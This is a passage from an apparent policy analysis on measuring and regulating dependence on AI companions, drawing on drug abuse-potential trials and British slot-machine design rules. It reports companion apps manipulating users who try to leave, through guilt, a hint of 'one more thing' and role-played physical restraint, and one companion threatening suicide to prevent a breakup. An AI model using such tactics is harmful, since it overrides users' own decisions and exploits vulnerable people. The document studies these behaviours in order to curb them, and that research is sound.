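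Simulated users allow longer and more varied tests. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, covering 809 behaviors in teenage and adult scenarios. In emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time and avoided pet names 13.3%. They were 20 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to offer emotional support without signs that it would build dependency. So a companion that did well in a trial with adults might behave worse with teenagers, apart from any difference in the users themselves. The simulated users are designed to push models toward failure, so these percentages don't estimate how often the behaviors occur in ordinary use.

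OpenAI tests emotional reliance with difficult cases, including some that its models were handling badly. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 97.6% for the October version. For under-18s, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter standards, which rule out romantic role-play, and reports that Astra did better on emotional reliance than the previous model. *CompanionBench* (2026) separates the substance of a reply from its warmth, because the single empathy score used in simpler tests can reward flattery.

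### Do the scores predict dependence?

No study seems to have shown that any of these scores predicts dependence in people. Huang and colleagues describe a violation as behavior that earlier work links to risk, not as demonstrated harm to a user. MIT Media Lab calls linking its scores to real outcomes an essential next step. OpenAI's score nearly doubled in seven weeks, reflecting a change in the model's replies, but the addendum has no figures on whether users became less reliant on ChatGPT.

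Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest to a validation, with mixed results. Among versions of one model, those that an AI judge rated as more relationship-seeking generally made people more attached. But the most dangerous version was only moderately warm, so a benchmark that counts every extra sign of warmth as worse would have wrongly ranked the warmest version as the most dangerous.

To settle the question, researchers would have to run the benchmarks and a human trial on the same companions and see whether the rankings agree, as Shram and colleagues did with liking scores and reports of drug abuse. They would need many companions, because with only ten, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and even the established liking scores had a correlation of only 0.52. With 20 companions, 0.44 would be enough.

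Until someone does this, the benchmarks provide about as much evidence as a receptor screen. They can help a developer decide which version to put into a trial, and a sudden change in a score is a good reason to investigate. A product with a low score should still be tested in humans.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a company wants to show that its companion is no more likely than a plain assistant to cause a loss of control. The trial would recruit adults as they sign up and randomly assign them to one of four groups:

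- The companion with its normal settings.
- The same model as a plain assistant.
- The frozen reference companion.
- A waiting list, whose members get the companion after 14 weeks.

To copy the several doses of a drug study, the company could add a group with the most affectionate settings that users can choose. The three product groups would go through five stages, lasting 20 weeks in all:

| Stage | Length | What happens |
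|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 weeks | Participants report loneliness, mood and sleep, and have no new AI |
| Introduction | 2 weeks | They use the product for at least ten minutes on ten days |
| Free use | 10 weeks | They use it as much or as little as they like |
| Pause | 2 weeks | A random half of each group loses access |
| Return | 4 weeks | Everyone has access, and the researchers stop all payments and reminders |

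The researchers would pay people to answer surveys, but would not pay them to use the companion after the introduction. Otherwise they could not tell whether people used it because they felt drawn to it or because they wanted to earn money. The pause would follow the design for planned interruptions, and in the last stage the researchers would see who returns without being prompted.

#### Outcomes

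The main outcome would be repeated loss of control. Each Sunday, participants would state the most time they wanted to spend with the product in the coming week, or say they wanted no limit. Participants would meet the definition if, in at least three of the last four weeks of free use, they exceeded their own limit by half or more and then said they regretted it. Someone who talks for three hours a night and wants no limit would not count, nor would someone who went over their limit once during a bad week. Clinicians who did not know which group participants were in would interview everyone who met the definition and a random sample of the rest.

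Participants would make the same weekly plan for the feed they already use. The trial would also measure liking and wanting, how many times a day participants open the app, their reaction to the pause, loneliness, sleep and time with other people.

#### Margins

The comparisons would copy those of a drug study, but with the share of people who lose control in place of average liking scores.

1. Among people with the plain assistant, the share who lose control of their usual feed must exceed the share who lose control of the assistant by more than 4.3 percentage points. This checks that the trial can detect a loss of control.
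2. The share who lose control of the companion must exceed the share who lose control of the assistant by less than 4.3 points.
3. The researchers would report how the companion compares with the reference companion, but this would have no pass mark until several products had been through the same trial.

The 4.3-point margin is the increase in the dependency profile that Kirk and colleagues linked to warmth. It is a starting point for the arithmetic, and no evidence shows that this much harm is acceptable. A regulator would have to choose the margin before the trial and defend it. A smaller one would be sensible if the clinicians' interviews showed that most people who lost control were seriously impaired.

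#### Stopping rules

Participants would be free to leave at any time and keep the money they had earned. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation that ended the session and alerted the researchers. People pressed it only for technical problems, but a longer trial with lonelier people would probably produce some reports of real harm. A clinician would call anyone who pressed the button, reported suicidal thoughts or showed a sharp decline in mood. If the clinician decided that someone should stop using the companion, the researchers would help them stop gradually, since losing it suddenly could make things worse.

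Every month, an independent board would compare the number of severe reactions in each group, counting suicide attempts, psychotic episodes and any other crisis that needed urgent care. The board would stop a group if it had more severe reactions than the plain-assistant group and the probability of an excess at least that large arising by chance was below 1%. With groups of equal size, ten severe reactions against one would meet this threshold, but nine against one would narrowly miss it. The board could also stop the trial on its own judgment, because it should not wait for a tenth crisis if the first few clearly had the same cause. Even if the companion looks safe, the board should not end the trial early, since loss of control may take months to appear.

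### How many people the trial needs

Nobody knows how many people would meet the definition of repeated loss of control. The best available substitute is Kirk and colleagues' dependency profile. The shares of people in each group with this profile are approximate because they were reconstructed from the published odds ratios and numbers needed to harm.

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number of people in each group is:

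n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

- p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people affected in the two groups.
- d is the difference the trial has to detect. If the aim is to rule out an increase as large as the margin, d is the gap between the true increase and the margin.
- 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of success.

For the effect of warmth, p₁ is 0.21, p₂ is 0.253 and d is 0.043. This gives 6.18 × (0.166 + 0.189) ÷ 0.00185, or roughly 1,190 people per group.

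| Aim | True shares | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the effect of warmth | 21% and 25.3% | 1,190 |
| Detect the effect of warmth plus emotional topics | 18% and 27.1% | 260 |
| Rule out a 4.3-point increase when the true increase is zero | 21% and 21% | 1,110 |
| Rule out a 4.3-point increase when the true increase is 2 points | 21% and 23% | 4,010 |

A trial with 1,190 people per group could either detect an increase as large as the one in Kirk and colleagues' trial or show that a harmless companion does not cause one. It would also be large enough to study lonely people separately if each group included at least 260 of them and the effect on them was as large as the combined effect of warmth and emotional topics. Under the FDA's reversed burden of proof, a company whose companion truly adds 2 points would need about 4,000 people per group to prove that the increase is within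 the margin, as the last row shows.

These sample sizes may be too small. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people with a warm AI and 800 with a cool one, which gave only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of 4.3 points. When a study with modest power finds an effect, the estimate tends to be too high. If the true effect were half as large, detecting it would take about 4,600 people per group. Their cool AI was also colder than an ordinary assistant, so the difference between a companion and an ordinary assistant could be smaller still.

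But a stricter outcome would probably affect fewer people, and a rare outcome varies less. If 5% of people lost control of their use of the plain assistant, a trial with 1,190 people per group could rule out an increase of about 2.2 percentage points instead of 4.3.

Some participants will also drop out. Kirk and colleagues lost only about 10% of theirs, but their trial was much shorter and paid participants for every conversation. If 20% left this longer trial, it would have to recruit about 1,490 people for each of the three product groups. With 500 people on a waiting list, 400 of whom stayed to the end, the trial could detect a difference in loneliness of about 0.16 standard deviations between the waiting list and a product group. The whole trial would then need about 5,000 people. If 61% dropped out or broke the rules, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, each product group alone would need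 about 3,050.

### When the model changes

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. If a 20-week trial had begun with the first release, the second would have come out at about the time the trial ended, before anyone had analyzed the results. A company can keep the people in the trial on one version, but its other customers will switch to the newer one.

Even an update that looks like an improvement can make one behavior worse. In Huang and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5.5 violated slightly fewer checks overall than Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to make clear that it was an AI was 16.3 points higher. The company can also change a companion by altering its instructions, memory or interface, even if the model stays the same. Comparing published scores will not reliably catch such changes, because the tests change too. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier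 system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones. The company therefore has to keep the old version and run both versions through the same test.

Drug regulation offers a useful precedent. The FDA does not typically reassess generic copies of a drug for abuse potential. But if a company wants to sell a controlled drug in a new strength or form, or for a new group of patients, it may need a modified assessment. The rules for companions could be similar:

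- After any update, the company runs the benchmarks on the old and new versions, including secret test conversations that an outside body holds. If no individual score worsens by more than a preset amount, the trial result stands.
- If a score does worsen, or the company changes the companion's memory, voice, notifications or personality, it runs a four-week trial of the new version against the old one. About 310 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in attachment.
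- If the company replaces the product or offers it to a new group, such as older people in care homes, it repeats the full trial.

Every update should be compared with the version tested in the full trial, not with the most recent version. Otherwise, five updates could each add one percentage point to the share of people who lose control, and together exceed the margin even though each one passed.

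The weak point of these rules is that most updates would pass on unvalidated benchmarks alone. A staged release would give better evidence. The company would offer the new version to a random half of consenting adult users for a month and compare how many in each half break the limits they set for themselves. With 100,000 people in each half, and 5% normally breaking their limits, the company could detect an increase of about a quarter of a percentage point, far smaller than any affordable laboratory trial could detect. Because the company would be testing its own product on its own customers, an outside statistician should specify the analysis in advance and have access to the raw data.

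## Gambling-machine design rules and their counterparts for companions

Trials and staged releases take weeks or months, but a company can alter a companion overnight. Gambling regulators often avoid this delay by restricting a game's features directly. In Great Britain, every spin of an online slot machine must last at least 2.5 seconds, whether or not anyone has shown that the particular game causes problems. A regulator could restrict AI companions in the same way if it knew which features lead people to lose control. That has been hard to establish even for slot machines, and some slot rules depend on things a conversation doesn't have, such as a stake.

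### How a machine's design prolongs play

Structural characteristics are the design features of a gambling product, such as its speed, that affect how intensively people use it. Some products cause far more trouble than others, which is why researchers suspect that these features matter. Delfabbro and Parke (2021), in *Challenges in the Measurement of Gambling Product Risk*, report that 60–70% of gamblers in Australian, New Zealand and British data name electronic gaming machines as the main cause of problems, while fewer than 2% name lotteries. Low participation doesn't explain the lottery figure. Meyer, Fiebig and colleagues note in *Development of an assessment tool to evaluate the risk potential* (2011) that lotteries were the most common type of gambling in Germany but had the lowest rates of problem gambling.

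Speed is the best-supported characteristic. A spin on a fast machine takes two or three seconds, so a player can bet more than a thousand times an hour. Delfabbro and Parke argue that this could be risky because people lose money faster, can more easily use the game to change their mood or zone out, and have less time to think between bets. Preliminary work by Corr and Thompson suggests that a five-second gap between bets is enough to make play less risky. Auer and Griffiths analyzed the accounts of 43,721 European online gamblers and found that faster games went with more bets per session and larger expected losses, partly because more bets fit into an hour when each one is shorter.

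Other player records also suggest that speed matters, with one exception. Among 100,000 British customers of one gambling website, days spent playing slots had the strongest association with warning signs such as repeated deposits within a session and play at unusual hours. But table games with a live dealer on video had stronger associations than the simulated versions, even though the live games run two to three times slower. Players may trust a human dealer more or enjoy the company. The records can't show whether live games cause more trouble or attract people who already have it, but they suggest that speed isn't the only thing that matters, especially for a product that sells company.

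A near miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols with the third just above the line. In a 2009 experiment with a simulated slot machine, Luke Clark and colleagues found that people enjoyed near misses less than ordinary losses, but near misses made them want to play more, at least when they had chosen the symbol themselves. But Delfabbro and Parke cite evidence that near misses may lose this effect when players see them repeatedly or when a machine produces too many.

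Machines can also present losses as wins. Suppose a player bets £1 across 20 lines and one line pays 30p. The player has lost 70p, but the machine flashes and plays a tune. Mike Dixon and colleagues found in 2010 that these outcomes made novice players sweat about as much as real wins did, and more than ordinary losses did. In later experiments, players recognized such outcomes as losses more often when the machine did not play a winning sound. Those experiments are good evidence for banning the celebration because they tested the effect of removing the sound. The studies measured arousal and misjudgment, but not whether anyone developed a gambling problem.

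### Scoring a game before release

Two tools, GamGaRD and ASTERIG, combine such features into a risk score, so a company or regulator can judge a game before anyone plays it. Both rely on the Delphi method, in which experts rate separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own.

The UK National Lottery's operator, Camelot, commissioned GamGaRD in 2007. Frith, Beetham and colleagues (2021), in *Gamgard Evaluation*, examined it for New Zealand's Ministry of Health. An assessor answers questions about ten factors:

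- how often players can bet
- whether they can play several games or place several stakes at once
- whether they can vary the stake
- the share of stakes that the game pays back
- the size of the jackpot
- near wins
- how continuously people can play
- how easily they can get access to the game
- how they can pay
- features that give an illusion of control

The result is a score from 0 to 100, divided into five bands from very low to very high risk. Betting frequency can contribute up to 40 points, continuity 10 and near wins only 4. Pop-up reminders, spending limits, time limits or feedback tools can improve a game's score.

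Of the 20 experts on the original panel, 15 came from the research unit at Nottingham Trent University where the tool's designers worked. The current version drew on 20 researchers, 20 clinicians and 20 people who had recovered from severe gambling problems. The designers don't disclose exactly how the answers combine into the final score.

The evidence that GamGaRD scores match harm is mixed. In a study of 4,932 Danish players, players of games that GamGaRD rates as high-risk were the most likely to be at risk themselves. But another evaluator compared the scores for six types of game with reports from treatment services, and for the five services that relied on what problem gamblers told them, the correlations varied widely and were not significant. Frith and colleagues also found that assessors could interpret the questions differently, and they knew of no evidence that the boundaries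 between the bands correspond to levels of harm. They judged the tool adequate as a preliminary screen, as long as nobody treats a good score as permission to go ahead.

ASTERIG, a German assessment tool, has published weights. The assessor gives each of ten criteria 0 to 10 points and multiplies the points by a weight between 4 and 8, for a maximum total of 620. Betting frequency and continuity have the highest weights, and light and sound effects have the lowest.

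Meyer and colleagues built a German tool with the same ten criteria but different weights. A panel of 26 experts cut a list of 61 characteristics to 14, and the researchers added two more from another study. They collected 719 questionnaires from gamblers, about half of whom had a gambling problem. Experts and gamblers ranked 12 types of gambling by risk, and the researchers used a regression to find the characteristics and weights that best reproduced the ranking. Betting frequency received three times the weight of continuity.

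The finished scores explained 84% of the variation in the odds of problem gambling across types of game in a German survey. This is a much closer match than the one between drug-liking scores and reports of abuse, but the test was also easier. It compared only a few types of game, and the contrast between slot machines and lotteries alone would produce much of the agreement. The experts also knew which games their patients had trouble with when they ranked the games, so the weights partly reflect the harm the tool was supposed to predict.

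Delfabbro and Parke tried ASTERIG on four products:

| Product | Time per game | Points for betting frequency | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming machine | 2–3 seconds | 80 | 522.5 | Very high |
| Online instant-win game | Under 2 minutes | 60 | 395 | High |
| Scratch card | 3 minutes | 50 | 330 | Moderate |
| Weekly lottery | A week | 0 | 212.5 | Low |

The order is sensible, but they point out that almost anyone could have guessed it. They consider the scratch card's score too high for a product that people with gambling problems rarely mention. The scale also compresses differences in speed. The machine is about 60 times faster than the scratch card but gets only 1.6 times as many points, and every game faster than five seconds gets the maximum. Some criteria overlap, so a fast game can gain points twice for the same quality. Any game with both lights and sounds gets full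 marks for sensory effects, however mild they are.

Their most serious objection is that ASTERIG leaves out the size of the stake, so a machine that takes $100 a spin can score the same as one that takes 50 cents. They would prefer a single measure of how much a person can lose in a given time, based on the stake, the speed of play and the share of stakes paid back.

Some of this criticism depends on Delfabbro and Parke's choices. Where ASTERIG's definitions were vague, they assumed fairly extreme play, such as an hour of scratch cards, which raised the scores they then called too high. Parke had also helped design GamGaRD. But those definitions are vague, and the point about stakes doesn't depend on any of the pair's assumptions.

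A similar checklist for companions would have the same trouble telling products apart. Nearly every chatbot is available at home, replies within seconds and never has to stop, so a coding assistant could score as high as a romantic companion. GamGaRD's discounts would also be a problem, because an app whose characters beg users to stay could lower its score by adding a break reminder.

### Britain's slot rules

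The British regulator introduced its design rules for online slots in October 2021. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) describes the main ones:

- A spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, and games may not include features that let players speed it up.
- Games may not offer autoplay, which keeps spinning without the player.
- Games may not celebrate a loss as a win.
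- Operators may not offer split screens or other functions for playing several slots at once.
- Players must be able to see how long they have played and how much they have won or lost.

Alongside these rules, the Commission permanently banned reverse withdrawals, in which a player cancels a request to take money out and gambles the money instead.

In January 2025 Britain extended most of the design rules to other online casino games, such as roulette and blackjack, and set a minimum of five seconds per round. That spring it limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24.

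Together, the limits on speed and stake cap how fast a player can expect to lose money:

Expected loss per hour = spins per hour × stake × (1 − return to player)

The return to player is the share of all stakes that a game pays back in the long run. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make 3,600 ÷ 2.5 = 1,440 spins an hour, which at £5 a spin comes to £7,200 in stakes. If the game returns 95%, the player can expect to lose 5% of that, or £360 an hour. A 20-year-old staking £2 a spin on the same game can expect to lose £144 an hour.

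This is an average, and an unlucky player can lose much more in an hour. The average also depends on the game's return, which the two limits don't control. At an 85% return, the expected loss would be £1,080. The stake limit was needed as well because, under the speed limit alone, someone betting £100 a spin could expect to lose £7,200 an hour on a game with a 95% return.

Either change would hardly affect a machine's ASTERIG score. A two-second spin and a 2.5-second spin both get the maximum points for betting frequency, and a variable stake with a limit gets the same points whether the limit is £100 or £5. For these rules, simple arithmetic about losses is a better guide than the expert panel's score.

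### What changed after October 2021

The Gambling Commission compared operators' data for the six months before and after the 2021 rules, and added three rounds of a public survey.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slot sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins in six months | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Stakes above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
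| Stakes above £100 in six months | 396,442 | 174,943 |
| Accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The Commission concluded that play had become less intense and that people had not raised their stakes to make up for slower games. If the figures for spins and sessions cover the same operators, the average session fell from about 182 spins to 155. But people started 20% more sessions, so the total number of spins rose slightly. The number of sessions longer than an hour also rose, by about 6%, though their share of all sessions fell.

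The survey showed less improvement in loss of control. The share of slot players who reported a recent binge was 33% in September 2021, 25% in December and 33% again in March 2022. The share who said they spent more time than they intended went from 42% to 34% to 37%, which the Commission considers statistically stable. Fewer people reported playing several games at once (31% before the rules and 22% in March). Players' awareness of time spent hardly changed, although games now had to display it. Their enjoyment didn't fall.

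Each round included only about 300 slot players, so a change of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The questions also covered people who had played at any time in the previous year, so someone answering in March 2022 might have been describing a binge from the summer before the rules took effect.

More importantly, the Commission can't say what caused the changes. It introduced all the rules together, so their effects can't be separated, and Covid restrictions were changing at the same time. Many operators had already adopted some of the rules voluntarily, which would make the effect look smaller. Some had also capped stakes on their own, which probably explains part of the fall in very large bets. The Commission had no comparison group of players under the old rules. It expected that linking later changes in gambling to the rules would be even harder, so a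 longer follow-up of the same kind would not solve this.

### Companion features that resemble gambling features

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) for dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. For each app, a researcher followed a script from signing up to canceling a subscription, and others annotated recordings of the session. This method shows which features exist but not how they affect users.

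#### Unprompted messages

The researchers left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. On Linky, apparent strangers send the user unprompted messages, and it can be hard to tell whether they are people or AI characters. A slot machine has no real counterpart, because it can't contact a player who has left. Autoplay also acts without the user, but it continues a session the player has already started, while a companion's message can start a new one.

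Gambling advertising and dating apps are closer comparisons. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes how Match Group drew people back to its dating service with notices that someone liked them, and became subject to a permanent US Federal Trade Commission order restricting deceptive advertising. A notification that a companion "misses you" is harder to call deceptive, because a user may know that an AI wrote it and still respond. The theory of cue-triggered "wanting" offers a better reason than deception for a rule on such notifications.

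#### Unpredictable rewards

Slot machines pay out after a number of spins that varies unpredictably, so any spin might win. Animals rewarded on this kind of schedule typically respond quickly and continue long after the rewards stop. Companions are unpredictable in a looser sense. The same message can get a dull reply one day and a touching one the next, and some apps generate pictures that may or may not turn out well.

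No experiment seems to have tested whether unpredictability itself keeps companion users talking, so the comparison with slot machines remains untested. Friends are unpredictable too, and a companion that gave the same reply every time would be boring. A proper test would send two groups the same number of special messages or pictures, one group on a fixed schedule and the other at random times, and compare how often people checked the app. Linky's game center also includes actual slot-machine mini games, and a regulator could apply the ban on celebrating losses directly to those.

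#### Affection levels

Rauh and colleagues found that levels and similar game-like features were common. A user typically raises a character's level by spending time with it or completing daily tasks. Other apps reward long conversations directly. Chen and Hiniker report that a companion on Nika AI writes a journal entry about its feelings after a conversation passes 50 exchanges.

A nearly full progress bar may look like a near miss on a slot machine, but a user at 95% really is close to the next level, while a near miss does not predict the next spin. Levels resemble a loyalty scheme more than a jackpot. They could still cause trouble because they reward heavier use and may make people reluctant to leave a relationship they have spent months building. A company could keep the levels but stop tying them to time, then measure whether people talked less.

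#### Paid unlocks

The comparison with gambling is much closer where money is involved. Apps sell subscriptions, in-app currency, and access to features such as pictures or voice calls. Across the five apps, Rauh and colleagues recorded 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information, including features whose price became clear only late in the process. Comparing prices is harder for a user who has already spent an hour creating a partner.

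A paid unlock can be an ordinary purchase, as when someone pays £3 for a specific picture and gets it. It becomes more like gambling if they pay £3 for a random picture and keep paying until they get the one they want. The rule on displaying net spending suits both cases, and would be particularly useful where an app's own currency obscures what things cost.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

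Obstruction of exit is the feature with the best evidence. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of real conversations for about 60 farewell expressions, such as "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with the well-being app Flourish, and 12% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. They were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of the longest ones contained a farewell.

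#### How often apps try to hold people back

The researchers then tested six apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a human user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers classified the replies by hand. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote them.

The results differed greatly between apps:

| App | Manipulative replies |
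|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The most common tactic, used in 34% of manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the character, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or role-played physically stopping the user. A few ignored the goodbye.

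Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the other companies intended the behavior. On three of the apps, they tested popular characters picked at random. Users had presumably written many of these, and may have wanted some of them, such as a vampire, to be possessive. But a company can test how its characters respond to a goodbye whoever wrote them, so this matters less to a regulator than it might seem.

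#### Whether it works

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes. Participants then had to choose one of three farewell messages to send. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages, average | Further time, average |
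|---|---|---|
| Wished the person a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Said it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Role-played grabbing the person's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complained that it had not had an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Objected that the person was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Claimed to exist only for the person | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Hinting that there was more to say worked best, and questionnaires suggested that curiosity was the reason. The other replies made some people angry enough to answer back, which added messages but not much time. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. Among 250 people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it.

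A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well after either length. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but didn't change how much people expected to enjoy continuing. Neither conversation was long enough to form an established relationship, so the tactic doesn't need one.

These experiments are well designed, but they show less about compulsive use than the much-quoted increase of "up to 14×" suggests. The multiple is large because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The strongest reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Participants also hadn't decided to leave themselves; the researchers told them to say goodbye, and they had nothing to lose by staying a little. Some of the effect is also ordinary turn-taking, since a remark like "I want to say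 one more thing" invites an answer in any conversation. The experiments show that a reply can delay an exit, but researchers would have to follow real users for weeks to find out whether daily exposure makes it harder to stop.

#### Whether users punish it

In the final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and imagined it came from an app they used. The arm-grabbing and the claim to exist only for the user made people much more inclined to quit the app (74 and 70 points out of 100, against 46 for a neutral reply), to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint of one more thing had no significant effect on any of these.

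Competition might discourage apps from clinging to users in ways that people find creepy, but the tactic that kept people longest did not hurt the company's reputation. This is the study's strongest argument for a rule. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary for a Harvard webinar, De Freitas (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive an intent to manipulate. Teaching people to spot the tactic might therefore help, although a good hook is hard to spot.

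Chen and Hiniker found similar behavior in real relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Such a threat from a partner of several months could plausibly keep someone in the conversation for much longer than 82 seconds. The sample is far too small to show how common this behavior is, and the researchers recruited some participants because they had posted about their experiences.

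### Which gambling rules carry over

Each game on a slot machine has a stake and a fixed length, and the British rules mainly regulate those. An hour of play can cost £7 or £7,200 depending on the machine's design, so limits on stake and speed can make it less harmful. Users of a free companion spend only their time. Slower replies would not reduce the time they spend, and might increase it if they stayed until they had said everything they wanted to.

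| British rule | Nearest equivalent for a companion | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per spin | A delay before each reply | No |
| Stake limit | A cap on spending per day or month | Only for paid features |
| No autoplay | No unprompted messages unless the user has turned them on | Partly |
| No celebration of losses | No levels or praise for long sessions | Partly |
| One slot game at a time | One character at a time | No clear reason for it |
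| Display of time and net spending | The same display | Yes |
| No reverse withdrawals | No attempt to reverse a decision to leave | Yes |

A short delay could still give users a moment to reflect, as the five-second gap between bets does. But a pause can also make a chatbot seem more human, as if it were thinking or typing. In the records, live casino games were slower but had stronger links with warning signs, which is a reason to test a delay before requiring one.

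The time display would be cheap to add and hard to object to, but there is little reason to expect it to help much, because about three-quarters of slot players in the British survey said they already knew how long they played. Break reminders, which some laws now require of companions, may have the same weakness, since users can usually see the time already.

The ban on reverse withdrawals is the most useful precedent. It protects a player's decision to withdraw money at the moment when the operator has most to gain from changing it. A similar rule for companions could let the character answer a goodbye warmly but forbid it to raise a new subject, express distress or ask the user to stay. Companies could check this automatically. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark, already uses an AI judge to check whether a model respects a user's wish to leave. The rule would need an exception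 for anyone whose goodbye sounds like a suicide note, because a cheerful farewell would then be dangerous.

The rule would also miss most exits, since people left without saying goodbye in more than three-quarters of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues searched. But farewells are most common in long conversations, where a user who is trying to stop most needs the rule. It also wouldn't require anyone to decide how much companionship is too much.

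A regulator of companions could also avoid the main weakness of the British evaluation, which could not separate the effects of the individual rules. In a staged release, a company could introduce a goodbye rule for one random group of adult users, turn off unprompted messages for another, do both for a third and change nothing for a fourth. If turning off the messages made no difference to how often people exceeded the limits they had set for themselves, the regulator could drop that rule and keep the other.

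## From test results to legal thresholds

Britain's slot rules apply to every online slot, regardless of the game's risk. US drug law varies its restrictions by drug, so officials need a way to turn many test results into a legal category. Governments in China, Europe and the United States are now writing rules for AI companions. Several of these rules refer to dependence, but none includes a comparable way to measure it.

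### How a drug gets its schedule

When the FDA concludes that a new medicine has abuse potential, it weighs the evidence under eight factors in the Controlled Substances Act. Seven of them have a rough counterpart for companions:

| Factor in the Act | Possible evidence for a companion |
|---|---|
| Actual or relative potential for abuse | Liking, wanting and loss of control, compared with other products |
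| Pharmacological effect | Which features change users' behavior |
| Current scientific knowledge | How the model works and how often it changes |
| History and current pattern of abuse | Accounts from users and clinicians |
| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | How many people lose control, for how long and with what results |
| Risk to public health | Suicides and other crises, lost contact with people |
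| Psychic or physiological dependence liability | Results of randomized pauses |
| Whether it is an immediate precursor (raw material) of a controlled drug | None |

The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, then sends a recommendation to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA makes the decision, but it cannot control a drug if the department recommends against it.

The Act does not weight the factors, and no particular liking score puts a drug in a particular schedule. Officials mainly ask which controlled drugs a new drug resembles. The DEA put lemborexant in schedule IV, for example, alongside zolpidem and suvorexant, which had similar liking scores.

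| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Dependence if abused | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No | Not a criterion | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes | May be severe | Oxycodone |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical, or high psychological | Ketamine |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Zolpidem |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Pregabalin |

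The schedule affects how easily patients can get the drug. A pharmacist can't refill a prescription for a schedule II drug, but can refill one for a schedule III or IV drug up to five times in six months. Almost the only legal use of schedule I drugs is approved research.

A drug's schedule can depend more on accepted medical use than on pharmacology. The sedative GHB is in schedule I, while approved narcolepsy medicines that contain it are in schedule III. For an AI companion, the sensible counterpart of medical use is a benefit that its developer has demonstrated in a trial, such as less loneliness among users than among people on a waiting list. Under a literal reading of the Act, a companion with a high potential for abuse would belong in schedule I with heroin because no regulator has approved it as a treatment, which would be absurd for a product that people buy for companionship.

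Officials can also change a drug's schedule after it goes on sale. The FDA approved the painkiller tramadol as an unscheduled drug in 1995, and an independent committee monitored reports of abuse. The DEA put it in schedule IV in 2014, after evidence of abuse had built up. The correction was slow, but without continued monitoring the drug would have stayed unscheduled.

Drug regulators monitor abuse through poison-center calls, treatment admissions and national surveys, which are slow and incomplete. The operator of an AI companion already records every session, so monitoring could be much faster, but the operator would also have to ask users how long they had meant to talk.

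### Four jobs for a threshold

A number in a law can do several different jobs:

- A trigger decides which products need testing. For drugs, it is activity in the central nervous system.
- A pass mark decides what a test result means, as the 11-point margin did in the esmethadone trials.
- A class boundary decides how strict the controls are. The boundary between schedules II and III is an example.
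- A use limit restricts what an individual can do, such as how often a patient can refill a prescription or how much a slot player can stake.

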